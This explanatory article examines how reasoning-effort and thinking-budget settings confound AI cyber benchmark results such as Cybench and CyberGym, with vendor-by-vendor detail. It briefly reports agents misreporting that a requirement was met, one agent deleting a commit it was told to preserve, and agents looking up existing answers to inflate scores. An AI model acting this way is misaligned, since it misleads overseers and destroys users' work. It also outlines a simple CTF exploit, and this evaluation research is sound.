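# Reasoning effort and thinking budgets in AI cyber benchmark results

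## Cyber benchmarks and reasoning models

AI cyber benchmarks are fixed sets of hacking tasks. Companies, governments and universities use them to measure how well a language model can find and exploit flaws in computer systems. Many of the top-scoring models are reasoning models, which generate text to work through a problem before they answer or act. Users can usually choose how much of this text a model produces, so one model may have several scores on the same benchmark. If a score is reported without this setting, readers can't tell which setting produced it.

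Published scores for the same model on the same set of tasks can differ a great deal. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 10.0% of 40 hacking challenges. A few months later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes that test AI models, published a joint report in which the American team ran the same 40 challenges, with bugs fixed in some of them, and o1-preview averaged 25.8%. Neither report states how much reasoning effort the model was set to use.

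OpenAI gave o1-preview no effort setting, so the two reports had none to state, and the setting cannot explain the rise in the model's score. The test conditions also differed, however. The Stanford team behind Cybench stopped each attempt after 15 steps and showed the model only its last three, while the American institute allowed 100 steps and showed the model the whole history of the attempt. Two models without built-in reasoning also did better under the institute's conditions: GPT-4o went from 12.5% to 21.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 17.5% to 26.2%. The conditions therefore probably account for a good part of the rise. It is less clear why o1-preview gained nearly twice as much as the other two. It may have made better use of the longer runs, or it may have been lucky, since each of the 40 challenges is worth 2.5 points. Models released since then do have an effort setting, so differences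 in effort are another possible cause when their scores differ.

### From a challenge to a score

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a hacking puzzle in which a player must carry out a successful attack to obtain a secret string, the flag. Human teams compete on them for points and prizes. Most involve cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) or exploiting running programs.

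Zhang and colleagues walk through an easy capture-the-flag challenge. The player receives the source code of a small website that asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. One file shows that the username and password are both "admin". Another compares the submitted codes with the correct ones using PHP's loose equality operator, which treats the boolean value true as equal to almost any string. A player who spots both mistakes logs in as admin, sends true in place of each code, and gets the flag.

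A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to attack anything. That software is the agent harness. US AISI and UK AISI describe theirs as a loop:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt with the task, a description of the available tools and a record of every step so far.
2. The model replies.
3. The harness turns the reply into a command, runs it in an isolated machine, adds the output to the record and starts again.

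The loop ends when the model submits the flag or runs out of steps. The isolated machine runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and the model can also use a Python interpreter, file-editing commands and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

Small changes to the harness can raise one model's score and lower another's. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their plain command line with a more flexible interactive terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20.0%, a gain of one challenge, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10.0%, a loss of three. Token limits can also distort the scores of reasoning models. The Stanford harness capped each reply at 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and under that cap o1-preview often returned nothing, presumably because its hidden reasoning had already used up the allowance. The team raised the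 cap to 32,768 tokens for that model alone. Otherwise, the benchmark would have recorded repeated failures that had little to do with hacking ability.

The solve rate is the share of challenges, or of attempts, that end with the correct answer. It depends on the choice of tasks, the number of attempts, the limits on each attempt and the rule for what counts as success. CTF challenges are scored all or nothing, so an agent that finds both mistakes in the website but then fails at the login scores zero. Zhang and colleagues also split each challenge into smaller questions and gave partial credit. On that measure o1-preview came first of eight models, with 46.8%, although it had solved fewer whole challenges than GPT-4o.

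The number of attempts affects scores through pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A task that the model solves one time in ten therefore has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. The American institute's results include such a task, a cryptography puzzle that o1, the successor to o1-preview, solved once in ten attempts. It adds a tenth of a task to o1's pass@1 and a whole task to its pass@10. Over all 40 challenges, o1's pass@1 was 34.5% and its pass@10 was 45.0%, and either figure could fairly be reported as "o1's score on Cybench".

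### Cybench and CyberGym

Cybench takes its 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues chose recent challenges to reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions in training. They rated each challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In their runs without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken humans longer than 11 minutes. In the American institute's runs, three of the five models solved one that had taken humans 75 minutes.

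*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger and closer to actual security research. It contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all found by a Google service that feeds software random inputs until something breaks. The agent gets a short description of the flaw, typically 24 words, and the code from before the repair, typically more than a thousand files. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, rather than find a flag. The benchmark runs the input on the program before and after the repair, and counts a success only if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not. A crash in both versions means the agent has hit some other bug.

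Wang and colleagues estimate that running the full set costs about $3,000 per model with thinking switched off, and they offer a random subset of 300 tasks for smaller budgets. To save money, they also turned thinking off or down in their main comparison, except for one model that did not allow it. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result in that comparison, at 17.9%. In a separate trial on the subset, thinking helped some models far more than others.

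### What changed with o1

Asking a model to think before acting is older than reasoning models. The Stanford harness required every reply to contain a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought and a log before the command. But the harness imposed this, and the text was short.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. In the models' system card, which describes their testing, OpenAI (2024) explained that it had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason. This method rewards a model for good outcomes, which strengthens the behaviour that led to them. According to the OpenAI (2024) system card for the full o1, dated 5 December, this training teaches the models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. That is useful in hacking, where the first idea is often wrong.

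The early scores were nonetheless unremarkable. On OpenAI's own collection of CTFs, with 12 attempts per task and up to 60 rounds of tool use in each, o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the collegiate ones and 13% of the professional ones. o1-preview scored higher, at 50%, 25% and 16%, which OpenAI attributed largely to its being better at following instructions. On Cybench, however, the American institute found o1 well ahead of o1-preview. OpenAI's December figures for o1-preview differ from those it published in September, a change it attributes to "updated evaluation methodology" without saying what it updated.

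Later in December, OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) introduced "reasoning_effort", a parameter that let developers set how long o1 thought before answering. It worked only on the new model. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O1's 'reasoning effort' parameter*, a user who sent it to o1-preview got an unknown-parameter error. The o1 that OpenAI shipped with the parameter was a retrained version of the model it had released two weeks before, and it used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview for a given request. Until then, a model's name and date had more or less identified what an evaluator was testing. Now evaluators also needed to record the effort setting, and competitors soon sold models with similar controls.

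An unreported setting can be a confound, a factor that differs between two results and could explain the gap between them. Suppose an evaluator runs model A at high effort and it solves 60% of a benchmark, then runs model B at low effort and it solves 50%. A may be better at hacking, or it may have scored higher because it had longer to think. To find out, the evaluator would have to run both models at the same effort level, or preferably at several.

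Reasoning effort is one of many confounds, and holding the others fixed does not remove it. US AISI and UK AISI gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, but warn that their comparisons mostly do not control for cost. A reasoning model can do a lot of work in a single message, so models given the same number of messages may do different amounts of work. The agencies' report records the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, but no effort level for o1.

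### Saturated tests, and where the setting still matters

Cybench is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the benchmark to distinguish between them. *Section 3*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's own test results, gives pass@1 scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview on the 35 challenges that Anthropic could run. The news site AI World instead reports the Opus 4.6 result as about 100% on pass@30, which would be a weaker achievement. Mythos Preview solved every challenge on the first attempt less than two years after the Stanford team's best model scored 17.5%.

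CyberGym is also saturating. The digest's page on *CyberGym* lists 51% for Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the main version of the test is already saturated, because a benchmark can stop being informative before scores reach 100% if some of the remaining failures have little to do with ability. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a founder of the security firm Armadin who had dismissed the public cyber benchmarks as "useless" by late 2025.

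Evaluators have responded with harder tests, and models have since solved some of those too. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into over a long series of steps. Its hardest is Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

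Effort has largely stopped mattering for the strongest models on the oldest tests, since extra thinking cannot raise a score of 100%, but other tests still have room. OpenAI has had to rebuild ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as a measure of whether a model can build a complete working exploit from a given vulnerability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on a harder test, ExploitGym. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on two groups of challenges but 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference in effort could easily create a one-point gap or hide a larger one.

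Many people will run cheaper models because the best ones cost too much or are not generally available. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's less expensive line, scores 65% on CyberGym, two points below Opus 4.6. Whether Opus 4.6 is worth the extra money depends partly on how long each model thought to reach its score and how much that thinking cost.

This also affects past results. A plot of Cybench scores from 2024 to 2026 combines results that different teams obtained with different harnesses, step limits and amounts of reasoning. The scores would rise under any choice of settings, but the plot could start with o1-preview at either 10.0% or 25.8%. That choice changes the slope, which forecasters use to estimate how fast AI hacking ability has grown.

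## What the effort and thinking-budget settings control

Developers offer two kinds of control over how much a reasoning model thinks. An effort level is a word, such as low or high, that goes to the model along with the task. The model is trained to do more work at higher levels. A thinking budget is a number that caps the reasoning tokens the model may use in one request, meaning a single call to the model. An agent harness makes a new request at every step, so a budget of 16,000 tokens resets each time. Limiting the whole attempt requires a separate run limit.

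How strictly a thinking budget is enforced depends on the software. With the open-weight model Qwen3, the software can cut off the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and insert an instruction to stop thinking and answer. Commercial budgets are looser. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for people who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, describes Claude's budget as "a target rather than a strict limit", and Google's *Gemini thinking* notes that Gemini 2.5 may overshoot or undershoot its budget. The strict limit is a separate setting, the maximum output per request, which counts the reasoning and the visible answer together. That kind of limit probably caused o1-preview's empty replies in the Stanford team's tests. OpenAI now advises developers who are new to its reasoning models to leave at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer, since they pay for the reasoning even when no answer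 follows.

An effort level is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", according to *Effort*, Anthropic's guide to Claude's version of the setting. It applies to everything Claude writes, including the commands it sends to tools, and it works even with thinking switched off. At low effort Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and combine operations, while at high effort it tends to make more calls and explain its plan first. A hacking agent at low effort may therefore try fewer commands and think less before each one.

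Claude also decides on each request whether to think at all, and according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, no effort level guarantees that it will. In an agent run, Claude usually does most of its reasoning on the first request and can skip it on later requests that only process a tool's output, even at max effort. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message makes Claude more likely to think on that turn. Two teams could therefore choose the same level and get different amounts of thinking because their harnesses contain different instructions.

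### How models learn effort levels

The clearest public example of effort set through text in the prompt is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), developers choose a level by writing a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Anthropic also writes Claude's effort value into the prompt, and a demonstration script in the company's guide is consistent with this. The API stores the processed start of a conversation for reuse, but when the script's third request changed the effort from medium to low, the API reused none of it and processed all 3,546 tokens again.

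An effort label would do little for a model that had not trained on it. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka describes two ways to teach a model to respond to these labels. Developers can train it to imitate many examples that pair each label with a response of suitable length, or they can use reinforcement learning and penalize tokens more heavily at low effort than at high effort.

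Thinking Machines Lab used the second method for Inkling, an open-weight model whose effort setting is a number between 0 and 1. The company has not published its formula, but in outline the reward for a response would be

reward = C − λ(e) × n

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, and λ(e) is the price per token at effort e, which falls as e rises. To take invented numbers, suppose that 5,000 extra tokens of thought would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90%, an expected gain of 0.3. At a price of 0.0001 per token the extra thought costs 0.5, and training teaches the model to stop early. At 0.00001 it costs 0.05, and training teaches the model to carry on. Neither price fixes a number of tokens. A hard problem, on which more thought helps a great deal, can still draw a long response at low effort.

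Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, used token budgets during training instead. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response scored 1, a wrong one scored 0, and any response that exceeded its budget scored −1. Moonshot trained nine versions of the model, one for each combination of three effort levels and three areas of work, with smaller budgets at lower effort levels. It then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine. An instruction in the prompt sets that model's effort level.

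OpenAI has not described how it trained effort levels into gpt-oss or GPT-5.6, but Raschka suspects it combined the two methods. With either method, the developer's choice of token penalties or example lengths determines how much the model thinks at each effort level, and people who test the model usually can't see those choices.

### OpenAI: named levels from the start

OpenAI's o-series models offered low, medium and high reasoning effort. According to Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, every OpenAI model before GPT-5.1 defaults to medium and rejects "none", so users could reduce the o-series models' reasoning but not switch it off.

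OpenAI has since added minimal and none below low, and xhigh and max above high. Few models accept the full range. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, but not minimal. The newest flagship models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, all reject requests that set effort to none, so they can't be tested with reasoning switched off.

Reasoning effort usually defaults to medium. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, part of the documentation for Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for model evaluations, lists "medium" as the default for nearly all of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 and "high" for the more expensive "pro" models. For GPT-5.1, Inspect's list gives "medium", but Microsoft gives "none". Microsoft's entry is probably correct, since it also specifies which levels the model accepts and how each works with tools. If so, anyone who tested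 GPT-5.1 without choosing a level tested it with no reasoning.

The default is also lower than the level OpenAI suggests for security work. Its guide lists security and code review among the common uses of xhigh, two steps above medium, but advises developers to use xhigh only when their own tests show a clear benefit. A cyber evaluation that uses the default may therefore understate what the model can do.

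Besides effort, GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models let users choose between standard and pro mode. Pro mode does more work on each answer and costs more. It is independent of effort, so a model can run in pro mode at medium effort, and a record that gives only the effort level omits the mode. OpenAI has also removed an older control, the sampling temperature, which the American and British institutes recorded in 2024. GPT-6 Astra rejects any request that sets it.

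### Anthropic: from token budgets to effort

Anthropic's first setting was a numeric thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later Claude models accepted through the 4.5 generation. Claude Opus 4.5 also accepted an effort level, and Anthropic advises users to set the effort for the task first and then choose a budget.

The Claude 4.6 generation introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long, guided by the effort level. Opus 4.6 still accepted a thinking budget. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic launched on 16 April 2026, returns an error if a developer sends one, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic's later models have no budget control either.

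Current Claude models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Xhigh was added after max, with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 have max but not xhigh, so max is one step above high on Opus 4.6 and two steps above it on Opus 4.7.

Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Anthropic notes that a request that omits the setting therefore runs one level lower on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, which matters when reproducing older scores. The Inspect documentation lists the default for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 as "adaptive", while Anthropic lists it as high for all three. Anthropic also warns developers that adaptive is a thinking mode, not an effort level, and confusion between the two may explain the discrepancy.

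Anthropic has also gradually removed the option to turn thinking off. Opus 4.8 accepted requests that disabled thinking at xhigh effort. Opus 5 rejects that combination and allows thinking to be off only at high effort or below, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Opus 5.5 rejects any request to disable thinking, according to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and thinking is also always on in Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

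### Google: from token budgets to thinking levels

Google also let users set a numeric thinking budget on Gemini 2.5, from 128 to 32,768 tokens on Pro and up to 24,576 on the smaller Flash and Flash-Lite models. A budget of 0 turned thinking off on the two smaller models, but users could not turn it off on Pro. With no budget set, Pro and Flash adjusted the amount of thinking automatically, and Flash-Lite did not think.

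From Gemini 3 onwards, Google uses named thinking levels, and the budget setting works only on the 2.5 models. Google lists four levels: minimal, low, medium and high. According to the Inspect documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and the Flash models from 3.7 onwards have no minimal level, and thinking still can't be turned off on the Pro models. The default is high for Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium for Gemini 4 Argon and most Flash models, and minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

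All three companies now offer named effort levels, and UK AISI has marked the token-budget option in Inspect as deprecated. Levels such as "high" have no common unit across companies, whereas a budget of 16,000 tokens was the same cap on Claude as on Gemini, even if the two models used different amounts of it.

### What happens to a request in Inspect

Inspect accepts one scale for every model, from none to max, and translates each value into something the model's API will take. The translation shows how far the setting that an evaluator types can differ from the setting that reaches the model. This is what Claude models receive for three of the values:

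| Claude model | "none" | "minimal" | "xhigh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.5 | no mapping listed | budget of 2,048 tokens | budget of 32,000 tokens |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | thinking off | low | high |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | thinking off | low | xhigh |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | thinking off, at high effort or below | low | xhigh |
| Sonnet 5.5 | no thinking at the start, short notes between tool calls | low | xhigh |
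| Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 series | thinking stays on | low | xhigh |

Setting reasoning effort to "none" in Inspect gives an evaluator a no-thinking baseline for Opus 4.8, but not for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. For those two models, Inspect leaves the thinking instruction out of the request, so they reason at their default effort, which is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.1. If the evaluator reports the value they typed, readers will see "none" beside a run in which the model could reason throughout.

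The other two columns can mislead in the same way. An evaluator who runs Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at "xhigh" is comparing Opus 4.6 at high with Opus 4.7 at xhigh. An effort curve for Opus 5 with points at both minimal and low shows the same condition twice, so any gap between those points is due to chance.

Inspect logs a warning in some of these cases. If a request turns thinking off on Opus 5 and also asks for more than high effort, Inspect lowers the effort to high and logs the change. It also logs a warning when it changes minimal to low on Gemini 3.1 Pro, or when someone tries to turn that model's thinking off. An error is better than a warning because evaluators can't overlook it. GPT-6 Astra's API returns an error for both none and minimal.

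The translation can also bypass a model's own effort setting. Inspect treats the whole Claude 4.5 generation as budget-only and converts "high" into a budget of 16,000 tokens. But Anthropic lists Opus 4.5 among the models with an effort setting, so "high" means something different for that model in Inspect than in Anthropic's API.

### How much thinking the settings produce

Even when a label reaches the model unchanged, it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of thinking. OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort and plotted accuracy against the average combined length of the reasoning and answer. The length axis has marks that double from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens for AIME 2025 (competition mathematics problems) and from 2,000 to 32,000 for GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions). The plots don't give the exact average length at each level. OpenAI does state that the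 smaller model averages more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem, presumably at high effort, the level used for its main results.

The extra length improves accuracy on these tests. Without tools, the larger model solved 50.4% of the AIME 2025 problems at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. Its scores on GPQA Diamond were 67.1%, 73.1% and 80.1%. OpenAI describes the returns as roughly log-linear, which means that each further gain in accuracy requires multiplying the length rather than adding a fixed amount to it. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, notes that gpt-oss defaults to medium, so a developer who doesn't change the setting gets accuracy closer to the 80.0% than to the 92.5%.

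How much a model reasons at a given effort label depends heavily on the task, and on easier questions it reasons very little. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of social bias in model answers, the larger gpt-oss model averaged 86 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The median at low was 0, so at least half of the answers had no reasoning.

Budgets have a similar problem, because a cap has no effect on a model that never reaches it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens on questions that take several steps to answer. By the paper's count, the model used 89 thinking tokens at the smallest budget and 1,267 at the largest, or about fourteen times as many for a hundredfold larger budget. The count is only a rough guide, since the API's own figures proved unreliable. Accuracy had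 stopped improving by a budget of 1,000 tokens, where it was 55.1%, compared with 54.7% at 10,000.

Agents show even more clearly the gap between how much a model is allowed to reason and how much it does. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for simulated robots and then repair them after seeing how they failed. They ran Claude Opus 5 with a cap of 32,000 thinking tokens per request and again with a cap of 4,000. The model used a median of 420 tokens a turn under the larger cap and 387 under the smaller. Session totals for the first draft of a program were also close, at 17,800 tokens under the larger cap and 18,600 under the smaller. The later repair sessions differed more, at 21,200 and 15,400.

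The team's explanation is that a single request rarely comes near either cap. A simpler one may be that the coding tool that ran Opus 5 never applied the caps, because Claude 5 models no longer accept a token budget, according to the Inspect documentation. The study did not set an effort level for these runs. The logs record one for only about one session in eight, and in those sessions it was xhigh.

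Chen and colleagues sensibly treat the two sets of runs as repeat samples of one model and draw no conclusion about effort, but they label the runs "Opus 5, high" and "Opus 5, low" in their results table. Before any feedback, the "low" runs had a success rate of 57%, compared with 41% for the "high" runs. After two rounds of feedback, the rates were 74% for "low" and 81% for "high". A reader who saw only the table could attribute both gaps to the effort setting, which seems to have had very little effect.

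### What "high" means from one vendor to another

The "high" effort setting tells a model to do more work than "medium" and less than "xhigh", if the model has an "xhigh" setting, but its place on the scale varies by vendor. It is the third of five levels on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the top level on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some Mistral models have only "none" and "high", so Inspect sends them "high" even when the evaluator asks for "low". A comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra "both at high" therefore tests Gemini at its maximum and GPT-6 Astra two levels below its own.

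The amount of work at each level also differs between models. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low, medium and high on the same 161 tasks. GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 2,381, 3,631 and 5,518 tokens per attempt, including thinking, so the total rose by about half with each step. Gemini wrote 1,659, 2,014 and 4,342, so its total rose by about a fifth from low to medium and more than doubled from medium to high. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly twice as much as Gemini at medium, but only about a quarter more at high.

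Raising the effort level also doesn't increase cost by a fixed factor, even for a single model. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at each of their effort levels and compared costs on the tasks that a model solved at every level. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from low to xhigh multiplied its average cost by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. They conclude that effort acts more like a multiplier on the work than like a ceiling that easy tasks don't reach. The Inspect documentation, however, describes GPT-5.6's effort as a ceiling, since the model may skip reasoning on prompts it judges easy. Both descriptions can be true, because a model can skip reasoning on a trivial prompt and still do more work than it needs to on a long task that it could have solved at low effort.

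Turning reasoning off did not always save money. On the tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning effort set to "none" and 5.4 at "low", and it cost 4.6 times as much at "none". The "none" setting removes reasoning from each request, but the agent can compensate by making more requests.

The effect of an effort setting can also depend on which service handles the request. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many companies' models, converts every shared effort level except low to high on Gemini 3 models, so a request for medium arrives as high. OpenRouter, a similar service, converts effort into a token budget for models that need one, and sets "high" at 80% of the maximum output the user allows. That gives a budget of 25,600 tokens when the maximum is 32,000, and 6,400 when it is 8,000. Inspect would send 16,000 in both cases. DeepSeek's own servers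 currently run low-effort requests to V4 Pro at high effort.

An effort level such as "high" can change meaning between versions of one model line. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. It recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking than on Sonnet 5, and it advises users to test the levels again instead of keeping their old setting.

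## Effort and the other limits on a run

Two evaluators can run the same model at the same effort level and get different scores, because effort is only one of the settings that control how much work goes into an attempt. The evaluator also chooses run limits, a maximum reply length, sampling settings such as temperature, and the number of attempts. These settings are easy to confuse because their names overlap. For example, "budget" can mean a cap on thinking tokens in one request or a cap on spending over a whole run.

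To measure the effect of effort alone, an evaluator has to hold the rest fixed. Sun and colleagues did this in their comparison of effort levels: for each model they kept the same tasks, instructions and harness and changed only the effort. These are their settings for SWE-Bench Pro, the set of software repairs:

| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Effort level | How much the model thinks and works throughout the run | Varied, up to xhigh or max |
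| Maximum reply length | Tokens in one reply, including its reasoning | 32,000 |
| Run limits | The whole attempt | 250 requests to the model and $5 |
| Sampling settings | How random the model's choice of words is | Each provider's default |
| Attempts | How many times the model starts the task afresh | 1 |

The effort level affects the model from its first request. A run limit usually has no effect until the attempt reaches it and the harness stops the attempt, although some harnesses tell the model about the limit so it can plan ahead. A maximum reply length cuts off one reply and lets the run continue, but the model may lose the command it was about to write. Temperature affects which words the model picks but doesn't directly affect how long it thinks. A new attempt starts over with no record of the last one.

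On hard tasks, a second attempt can help much less than more effort. Sun and colleagues also analysed published runs of DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, and estimated how often a model would succeed if it could retry once after a failure. The data included four runs per task at each effort level. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, would solve 2.8% of the tasks with two attempts at low effort and 70.6% with two at xhigh. For the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 59.6% and 79.9%, and the xhigh attempts cost 3.6 times as much as the low-effort ones.

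### Temperature, top-p and reply length on CTF challenges

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, tested three of these other settings on hacking challenges: temperature, top-p and maximum reply length. Top-p, like temperature, controls randomness. The model picks each token from the smallest group of most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p, so a top-p of 1.0 excludes no tokens.

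The team built CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges from the larger NYU CTF Bench. They rated difficulty by how many of 12 earlier agent set-ups had solved each challenge, and left out any that were trivial or close to impossible. They used D-CIPHER, in which several specialised agents divide up planning and execution. The baseline was a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and a cap of 4,096 tokens per reply. They also tried temperatures down to 0, top-p values down to 0.25, and caps of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

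Claude Sonnet 4 did best at the baseline in all three tests, solving 38 of the 50 challenges. At top-p values from 0.25 to 0.85, it solved 32 to 34. GPT-4.1 solved 20 at the baseline and at most 21 at any temperature or top-p. When the team doubled the model's reply limit to 8,192 tokens, it solved only 10.

Claude's three best results have the same score and settings, so they are probably one run that appears in three charts. If that run was lucky, all three peaks are due to luck. GPT-4.1's drop is larger and harder to explain. Shao and colleagues suggest that longer replies overwhelm the model's attention, but a higher cap allows longer replies without requiring them. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so few of its replies should need more than 4,096 tokens, and something else may have gone wrong in those runs.

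The 4,096-token cap limits reasoning models more than others, as o1-preview's empty replies suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose thinking users can't turn off, solved 24 challenges, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32, and the cap may be part of the reason. The study did not vary reasoning effort, but its results suggest that a CTF score can change by several challenges out of 50 when effort stays the same and a related setting changes.

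### How effort changes an agent run

The most detailed evidence of how effort affects an agent's loop comes from tasks other than hacking. Sun and colleagues used software repairs and command-line tasks. CLASHarness tests how agents operate a computer when other agents give them false information, and PostTrainBench tests whether agents can train language models. The command-line tasks are the closest to hacking, since hacking agents also work by typing commands and reading the output.

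At higher effort, a model thinks more at each step. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, ran Kimi K3, whose full reasoning is visible, on the same tasks at four effort levels (none, low, high and max). It generated 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens per attempt at max as at low. On customer-service tasks the number of turns barely changed, so the model thought longer at each one. On software repairs it also took more turns.

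Effort also affects which actions the model takes. Zeng and colleagues sorted Kimi K3's reasoning by purpose and found that, as effort rose, a larger share went to looking things up, interpreting results, checking work and recovering from errors. The share spent working things out from information already available to the model fell or stayed flat. A hacking agent with the same tendency would read more of a program's source code before trying an attack. Sun and colleagues found that agents also look up existing answers more often at high effort, which can inflate a score.

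Much of the extra work is checking. Sun and colleagues had a model label the steps in a sample of runs. On Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 checks per task at its lowest effort and 12.3 at its highest on tasks it solved at both levels, so the extra checks did not change whether it solved them. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

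Checking doesn't help if the model checks the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's test found that it did not. The low-effort run passed. In another task, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did more checking at max effort but also rewrote a repository's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to preserve. Its lower-effort run passed. This is less of a problem in CTF challenges, because a flag is either right or wrong and the agent can often find out immediately.

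More turns also mean more rereading, since the harness sends the model the whole record of the run at every step. On software repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, it averaged 14.7 requests per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. Requests roughly doubled, but the cost of the text it read rose three and a half times, from $0.17 to $0.60 per task. In the DeepSWE runs, reading accounted for 69–91% of the cost at every effort level, and reasoning for at most 15%.

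Rereading also explains why GPT-5.6 Luna, with its many extra requests, cost more at "none" than at "low". Its reading cost about 12 times as much, $0.0258 against $0.0021. Kimi K3 followed the same pattern. On some benchmarks it wrote about 12 times as many tokens in replies and commands at "none" as at "low", and over the whole study it used 1.48 million more tokens while solving slightly fewer tasks. Without separate reasoning, the model interpreted command results in its visible replies.

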